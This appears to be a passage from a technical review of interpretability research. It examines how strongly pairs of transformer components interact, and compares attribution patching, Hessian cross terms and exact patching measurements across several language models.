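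Khemais checked this bound at 12 places in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and found no violations. The bound was 12 to 111 times the derivative estimated from small random changes, with a median of 71. A version that uses only the weights and the attention p_k was typically 170,000 times too large.

Bounding an interaction between distant layers would require multiplying such factors across all the layers in between, which Khemais leaves open. If every layer added a factor of 71, five layers would make the bound almost two billion times too large. Another difficulty is that the bound is small when the attention weight p_k is close to zero, even though a large patch can still move the head's attention to that token. The bound also holds only at the point where it is evaluated, so saturation limits it as it does the cross term.

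Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that interactions vanish where the network is linear, and their limit on the interaction depends on curvature. Khemais suggests that the attention bound supplies the constant missing from their work, but that bound applies to the first derivative, which can be large even in a linear network. A separate result in Khemais's paper does bound curvature, for normalisation followed by an MLP within one layer. In small trained transformers, this second bound was 650 to 2,400 times as large as the greatest curvature found by sampling.

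Khemais also measured interactions across layers directly in five small four-layer transformers, testing 18 sets of edits that each covered at least two layers, with 80 pairs of inputs per set. The remainder from interactions across layers had a median size of 0.59 logits, compared with 0.30 for the total interaction. The remainder and the single-layer terms often partly cancelled each other, so a bound on either alone would not predict the total.

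Khemais searched Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for the components behind the indirect-object task, once for each of five pairs of names. Three of the five circuits contained both a head and an MLP layer, and in each of these Khemais set one head and one MLP layer to zero, separately and together. The interactions were 6.6%, 12.4% and 32.7% of the sum of the sizes of the two separate effects. The head and the MLP were in different layers in all three cases, and setting a component to zero overwrites it, so some or all of each interaction could come from a linear connection between the two. Measuring the same pairs with additive shifts would show how much of each interaction is nonlinear.

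## What exact measurements of interactions show, 2026

Khemais measured three pairs of components exactly. Larger-scale measurements by other groups in 2026 also help to judge the approximations. Some directly test whether the interaction grows in proportion to the size of each patch, in which case a cross term is a good estimate. Others help to distinguish nonlinear interactions from those that arise because one component feeds another.

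### One head against the rest of the model

Vaidyanathan and colleagues divide the network at one layer into a single head and its *bypass*, which is the residual stream entering the layer plus the outputs of the layer's other heads. The rest of the network receives the sum of the two. Each part can take its value from the original or the contrasting input, which gives the four scores in the interaction formula. Two scores come from the original and contrasting runs, which all heads share. The third comes from an ordinary patch of the head's contrasting output into the original run, and the fourth from restoring the head's original output in the contrasting run. Measuring all 144 heads of GPT-2 small therefore takes 290 runs per prompt pair, compared with more than 10,000 for all pairs of heads.

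A head's *contribution* here is the score with its original output minus the score with its contrasting output. The interaction is the head's contribution in the original run minus its contribution in the contrasting run, and it has the same sign as I_ij. Because the head and the bypass are summed, the interaction comes entirely from nonlinearity later in the network, so it equals an averaged Hessian between the two changes.

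The researchers measured this on 1,000 pairs of indirect-object prompts, where the contrasting sentence in each pair had three different names. The table gives average logit differences for some heads.

| Head | Role | Contribution in the original run | Contribution in the contrasting run | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | 0.294 | 2.575 | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | name mover | −0.473 | 1.085 | −1.558 |
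| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.249 | −1.614 | +0.365 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | 1.214 | −0.021 | +1.236 |
| L5H5 | helps detect the repeated name | 1.082 | 0.020 | +1.062 |
| L4H11 | helps detect the repeated name | 0.451 | 0.001 | +0.451 |

L9H9's interaction is almost eight times as large as its contribution in the original run. It contributes more than any other head in the contrasting run, where little else promotes the right name, but ranks 12th in the original run. L9H6 appears to do harm in the original run. Attribution patching and its Hessian correction both estimate contributions in that run, so even a perfect estimate would rank L9H6 142nd out of 144 heads.

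L5H5 and L4H11 show the reverse pattern. They belong to a group of nine heads that detect the repeated name, and their output is useful only when the rest of the model is also processing the original sentence. Ranking heads by their contribution in the contrasting run leaves eight of the nine outside the top 26. Ranking by the original run includes all nine, but moves the four backup heads that most resemble name movers from ranks 4–12 down to ranks 15–128.

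L4H11 is also the head whose effect attribution patching badly underestimated in Zhang and Wang's experiments. They used a different contrasting input, so its interaction may have been different there. Still, a linear estimate could plausibly fail for a head whose effect depends on the rest of the network.

### How the interaction depends on the two inputs

The averaging formula predicts weak interactions when the two inputs are very similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by ranking all heads by their contributions in each of the two runs and correlating the rankings. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the inputs differ by one word. It was 0.919 for indirect-object sentences with the names swapped, but only 0.509 when the contrasting sentence had three different names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three different names was 0.15.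 A method that ignores interactions can therefore look much better on closely matched inputs than on others.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also gradually moved six heads with different roles from their original values to their contrasting values. The average interaction with the bypass grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. If this growth were exactly linear, the slope along the head's patch would differ between the original and contrasting runs by the same amount at every point. Subtracting one run's attribution patching estimate from the other's would then give the whole interaction for all heads at once, with only two backward passes. They used exact patches throughout, so they did not test this shortcut.

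This evidence favours second-order methods but is incomplete. A cross term computed at the unpatched run is accurate only if the interaction also grows linearly as the bypass changes, and the bypass usually changes far more than one head. An average over 1,000 prompts can also look straight even when the curves for individual prompts bend in different places.

Interactions were mostly absent from 129 artificial models made with Tracr, a program that compiles hand-written code into transformer weights. Researchers use such models to test methods for finding circuits because they already know the correct circuits. In 99 of the models, every interaction between a component and its bypass was below 0.00001. Tracr stores each variable in separate directions of the residual stream, so the effects of two changes add unless a later operation combines the variables. In the other 30 models, the interaction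 was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output. A method that always predicted zero interaction would do very well on this benchmark.

### Pairs that look like AND gates

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also patched pairs of heads into the original run. The pair values they report equal −I_ij, so their −0.503 corresponds to an I_ij of +0.503. Pairing each of the four S-inhibition heads with each of the nine heads that detect the repeated name gives 36 pairs. I_ij is positive for all 36, as it is for an AND gate, and ranges from 0.004 to 0.503.

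However, these pairs are serial and the patches overwrite activations, so even a linear connection gives a positive I_ij, equal to the part of the earlier head's contribution that passes through the later head. If the connections were linear and the earlier heads worked only through the four S-inhibition heads, each earlier head's four interactions would add up to its contribution. The table compares this sum with the contribution.

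| Earlier head | Contribution in the original run | Sum of its four interactions |
|---|---|---|
| L5H5 | 1.082 | 1.013 |
| L3H0 | 0.544 | 0.446 |
| L4H11 | 0.451 | 0.495 |
| L6H9 | 0.443 | 0.520 |
| L5H9 | 0.380 | 0.402 |
| L0H1 | 0.181 | 0.147 |
| L0H10 | 0.172 | 0.181 |
| L5H8 | 0.106 | 0.223 |
| L2H2 | 0.059 | 0.060 |

For eight of the nine heads, the sum is between 81% and 117% of the contribution. Most of these interactions could therefore come from nearly linear connections. The match does not prove this, because nonlinear effects may cancel in the sum. Some effects may also be counted twice, since S-inhibition heads in layer 7 can feed those in layer 8. The result applies only while the rest of the model processes the original sentence. When the bypass changes as well, the contributions of these heads almost disappear, and that effect is nonlinear.

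The additive cross terms of these 36 pairs could thus be close to zero, while the blended ones come close to the measured values.

### Pairs that look like backups

Backup heads have interactions of the opposite sign. L10H2 contributes 0.05 when the three name movers are intact and 0.31 when all three are patched, so its interaction with the group is −0.26. L11H2 goes from −0.36 to +0.24, so it harms the intact model but helps the patched one. These two heads account for 81% of the summed interactions between all eight backups and the name movers. Three of the four backups that most resemble name movers (L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0) hardly respond.

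A head's interaction with its bypass doesn't show whether the head is a backup. L10H10 has an interaction of −0.37 but doesn't respond to the loss of the name movers, while L10H2 does respond and has an interaction of only −0.07. Finding out which components a head interacts with still requires an experiment on those components.

A linear network can produce even a change from harmful to helpful. Suppose that on the original input, the name movers write 1 and a later head writes 0.5 minus 0.6 times their output. On the contrasting input, both write 0. The score is the sum of what they write.

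| Patched | Name movers write | Later head writes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| name movers | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| later head | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The interaction is 0 − 0.5 − 1.0 + 0.9 = −0.6. The later head lowers the score by 0.1 while the name movers work and raises it by 0.5 once they are patched, but it never switches on. The interaction is zero when the shifts are additive.

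This may be close to what happens in GPT-2 small. Ahmad and colleagues report that seven of the ten heads in the indirect-object circuit that their intervention can affect respond linearly, and all seven oppose the signal that changes. If the backups work this way, a blended cross term at the unpatched run would capture much of the redundancy.

Backups also occur among MLP layers. On the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, ablating MLP1 lowers the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP2 lowers it by 0.517, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107, so their I_ij is −0.216. Earlier researchers had described the early MLP layers mostly as a chain, in which I_ij should be positive. It is positive for MLP0 paired with each of the next three layers.

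The largest interaction in these experiments is between two groups of heads, the 26 in the indirect-object circuit and the other 118. Patching the circuit lowers the logit difference by about 4.8, but patching all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. Patching the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already patched. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report the interaction as −2.52, which is +2.52 in the convention of I_ij.

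### Finding backups by removing the name movers first

Gong and colleagues developed a method for finding interactions called *conditional co-ablation*. The researcher chooses a set of components, such as the three name movers, and measures how strongly ablating each remaining head changes the output, first with the set intact and then with it removed. The heads whose effect grows most are the most likely backups. The search takes two runs per candidate plus two shared by all candidates. They prove that the change in a candidate's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with the removed set, including those among three or more components.

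They tested how well this finds the eight known backups among the 141 remaining heads of GPT-2 small. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where chance is 0.5.

| Score for each head | AUC |
|---|---|
| Exact ablation, intact model | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching, intact model | 0.650 |
| EAP-IG, intact model | 0.581 |
| AtP* with GradDrop, intact model | 0.665 |
| Gradient, after removing the name movers | 0.767 |
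| Exact ablation, after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in exact effect | 0.941 |
| Growth in AtP* score | 0.938 |

Even exact ablation of the intact model does little better than chance. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal causes, the average AUC for finding the backups was only 0.40. Success therefore depends on removing the right components, not merely on disturbing the model.

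The last row, which nearly matches exact ablation, is the most relevant to second derivatives, because AtP* computes its scores from gradients, and the change in a gradient after a removal is an averaged mixed second derivative. But the comparison tests only the ranking of the estimates, not their size, and it uses gradients from before and after the removal, whereas a cross term uses only the intact model.

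Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant head. The proof doesn't cover cross terms, because they describe pairs of heads. Cross terms could detect a backup that already responds slightly to small changes in the name movers, but not one whose second derivatives are all zero until the name movers are almost fully ablated.

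The recovered heads mattered to the behaviour. Adding them to the circuit reduced its incompleteness, a measure of how much the circuit leaves out, from 0.47 to 0.24. The method still requires the researcher to know which components to remove first.

### An interaction that half-strength changes almost miss

The clearest evidence against extrapolating from small changes comes from DNABERT-2, a language model trained on DNA sequences. In *Structure is not mechanism*, Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) studied rows of the matrices that produce the outputs of the model's MLP layers. Each row produces one entry of the layer's output vector, so scaling the row scales that entry. They chose rows with unusually large outputs and used the model's prediction error, or loss, as the score.

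Zeroing one row in layer 9 raised the loss by 0.0218, and zeroing another row in that layer raised it by 0.0064. Zeroing both raised it by 2.0400. The interaction is therefore +2.0118, about 70 times the sum of the separate effects. The two rows are in the same layer, so neither feeds the other, and the whole interaction comes from nonlinearity later in the model.

The researchers repeated the experiment at half strength, scaling both rows to 50% of their original values. If the interaction were purely second-order, halving both changes would reduce it to a quarter, or 0.503. The measured value was 0.0528, about a tenth of that. The interaction therefore grew 38-fold from half to full strength. A second-order term would grow 4-fold, a fifth-order term 32-fold, and a sixth-order term 64-fold.

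A second-order extrapolation from half strength gives 4 × 0.0528 = 0.21, which misses about 90% of the full interaction. The Hessian at the intact model could give an even worse estimate, but Tzanakakis and colleagues did not compute it.

Half-strength changes still identified the right pair. The researchers altered many combinations of ten rows and fitted a model with an effect for each row and an interaction for each of the 45 pairs. This pair had the largest coefficient at both strengths. Adding the pairwise terms raised the share of variance explained in held-out combinations from 0.52 to 0.89 at half strength, and from 0.58 to 0.79 at full strength. The larger unexplained share at full strength is consistent with interactions among three or more rows.

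In layer 7 of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small text model, setting row 161 to zero raises the loss by 287%, and setting row 749 to zero raises it by 2.2%. Setting both to zero raises it by only 2.1%, so removing row 749 prevents almost all the damage from removing row 161. Setting row 227 alone to zero raises the loss by 699%. Row 227 interacts positively with row 749 and negatively with row 161.

This cancellation looked like a programming error, so Tzanakakis and colleagues repeated the measurements with separately written code and got the same values. They do not offer a mechanism. Because they chose these rows for their extreme outputs, the results show what can happen but not how typical pairs behave.

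### Components whose effects nearly add up

Interactions were much weaker in other exact measurements. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) tested 105 pairs of MLP neurons in four language models to check a method for finding neurons that control behaviours such as refusing a request. They divided the size of each pair's interaction by the size of its joint effect. In Qwen3-4B, this ratio averaged 2.2% for neurons with measurable separate effects.

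Liu and colleagues' explanation is that neurons in one layer compute their outputs independently. That rules out serial connections within the layer but not nonlinearity in later layers, as the two rows in DNABERT-2 show. The small size of the changes may matter more, since one neuron usually changes the residual stream only slightly. The figure also leaves out neurons whose separate effects are too small to measure, and backups would be among these. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot rule out interactions in behaviours that depend on many neurons with tiny effects.

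Sparse autoencoder features fall between these extremes. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) removed random subsets of the 16 most active features at one position in a prompt. They recorded the model's behaviour for 384 subsets, fitted an additive model to 256 of them and tested it on the other 128. The *additivity residual* is the share of the variance that the additive model does not explain.

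At the main layers studied, which lie fairly late in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, additive effects left a median of 1.5% to 8.2% of the variance unexplained across six behaviours. Even when only 5% is unexplained, the typical error is 22% of the standard deviation. Adding pairwise terms improved the ranking of unseen subsets in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour.

Three further results fit the view that interactions depend on patch size and on the curvature of later layers:

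- Halving the removed contributions lowered the residual in eight of nine cases.
- The residual was usually larger in early layers, which have more of the network after them. For copying a name in GPT-2 small, it was 30% at layer 4 and 1.3% at layer 10.
- When the researchers described the same changes by randomly rotated directions instead of by features, the median residual rose in all 18 cases. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it rose from 2.2% to 12%.

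The last result also means that the size of pairwise interactions depends on how a researcher divides the activation into components. The Hessian's off-diagonal entries likewise change when the directions rotate.

Effects were much less additive when Ma and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B by adding 16 feature directions at different layers. The additive model left 64% of the variance unexplained, and adding pairwise terms reduced this to 39%. Because the features are in different layers, earlier ones can affect later ones. The score was the model's accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions, which changes only when an answer flips, so its second derivative would be zero almost everywhere. Using the Hessian would require a smooth score instead, such as the log probability of the right answer.

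Ma and colleagues' pairwise terms are also averages over random subsets of the other features. An I_ij measured with every other component intact can differ from these averages in size and even in sign.

### Using a few exact measurements to correct the rest

Exact measurements can also improve the estimates themselves. Zhang and colleagues do this for single effects with *Guided-AP*, which works in two settings.

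On one prompt, the method starts with attribution patching estimates for all neurons in a layer, then runs 256 exact patches. The first 64 are a pilot on neurons that cover the whole range of estimates. The method uses the pilot's median error to correct the estimate for every unmeasured neuron. The other 192 patches replace the largest remaining estimates with exact values.

For example, if the exact effects in the pilot are typically 0.002 higher than the estimates, the method adds 0.002 to every estimate whose exact effect was not measured. This helps when most errors have the same sign. In about half of the cases examined in Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the errors had the same sign.

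The comparison method, *verify-more*, uses the same computing time to patch the interactions with the largest estimates exactly, and leaves the other estimates unchanged. Guided-AP had 17% to 26% less error than verify-more on three tasks in Gemma-2-9B, 11% to 24% less in Qwen3-14B, and 14% to 18% less in Qwen3-32B. The pilot has to be representative. When the researchers took the correction from the largest estimates instead, the error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled on two of the Gemma tasks.

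The time saved depends on the accuracy required. On the indirect-object task in Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP brought the average error below 1% of the total effect 7.9 times faster than verify-more. On subject–verb agreement, verify-more reached the same threshold in a third of the time Guided-AP took. On factual completion, Guided-AP reduced the error only to 1.20%.

### Reusing corrections on other prompts

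The second setting uses many prompts for the same task. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 prompts, then used them to correct attribution patching's estimates of the average effects on 100 new prompts, without further patches. On factual completion, this reduced the error by 75% to 79% in two models. Using the 1,600 measured effects directly as averages gave 5.8 to 14.9 times as much error, because attribution patching's errors vary less from prompt to prompt than the effects do.

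The same correction increased the error by 52% on the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers had chosen heads with large estimates on each calibration prompt, so the measured errors were not a fair sample of each head's errors.

They also used the calibration prompts to decide which heads to patch exactly on each new prompt, but this worked less well. With 10,000 prompts and 16 exact patches per prompt, it reduced the error on the indirect-object task by 12% in Qwen3-8B but increased it by 29% in Qwen2.5-7B. When they projected the compute for only 1,000 prompts, verify-more was significantly better in 108 of 120 comparisons and the learned choices were better in none. Lower average error did not reliably help to find the ten most important heads.

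### Guided-AP against the Hessian correction

Zhang and colleagues compared Guided-AP with Hessian-vector products (HVPs) on 30 prompt groups in Gemma-2-9B. The HVP methods corrected only the 256 neurons with the largest estimates in a layer of 14,336. The table gives the error as a percentage of the total effect and the time per layer in seconds.

| Method | Indirect object | Factual | Subject–verb agreement |
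|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.474% (0.3 s) | 1.828% (0.3 s) | 1.404% (0.3 s) |
| Verify-more | 1.292% (2.6 s) | 1.725% (1.3 s) | 0.909% (1.7 s) |
| One HVP step | 1.321% (19 s) | 1.758% (19 s) | 1.029% (19 s) |
| Five HVP steps | 1.313% (169 s) | 1.757% (169 s) | 0.928% (170 s) |
| Integrated Gradients, eight points | 1.313% (147 s) | 1.757% (147 s) | 0.924% (146 s) |
| Guided-AP | 0.952% (2.7 s) | 1.230% (1.3 s) | 0.723% (1.6 s) |
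| Exact patching of every neuron | 0 (125 s) | 0 (53 s) | 0 (69 s) |

The derivative methods do worse mainly because they leave more than 14,000 neurons uncorrected. They seem accurate on the 256 neurons they do correct. Five HVP steps and Integrated Gradients agree almost perfectly, which suggests that both are close to the exact effects of these neurons. One HVP step achieves 95%, 99% and 78% of the same reduction on the three tasks.

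The HVP corrections are slow. Five HVP steps on 256 neurons took longer than patching all 14,336 neurons exactly, on every task. A single step on 256 neurons took at least seven times as long as verify-more, which had a lower error. So for single effects in models of this size, exact patches are the better way to correct attribution patching. This does not apply to pairs, because one HVP estimates a component's interactions with all its partners.

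### The missing comparison for pairs

One could extend Guided-AP's approach to pairs by measuring a few pairs exactly and correcting the remaining cross terms. This would work only if the cross terms' errors followed a pattern. A shared correction might not help in a layer like SmolLM2's, where even the sign of the interaction changes from pair to pair.

None of these seven studies reports comparing Hessian cross terms with exact pairwise interactions in a language model. Zhang and colleagues measured the size of the cross terms in Qwen3-8B, but only to explain the noise in their random-sign estimates. The 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit would be a practical test because they form only 325 pairs, but the exact runs and the derivatives would have to correspond to the same intervention.
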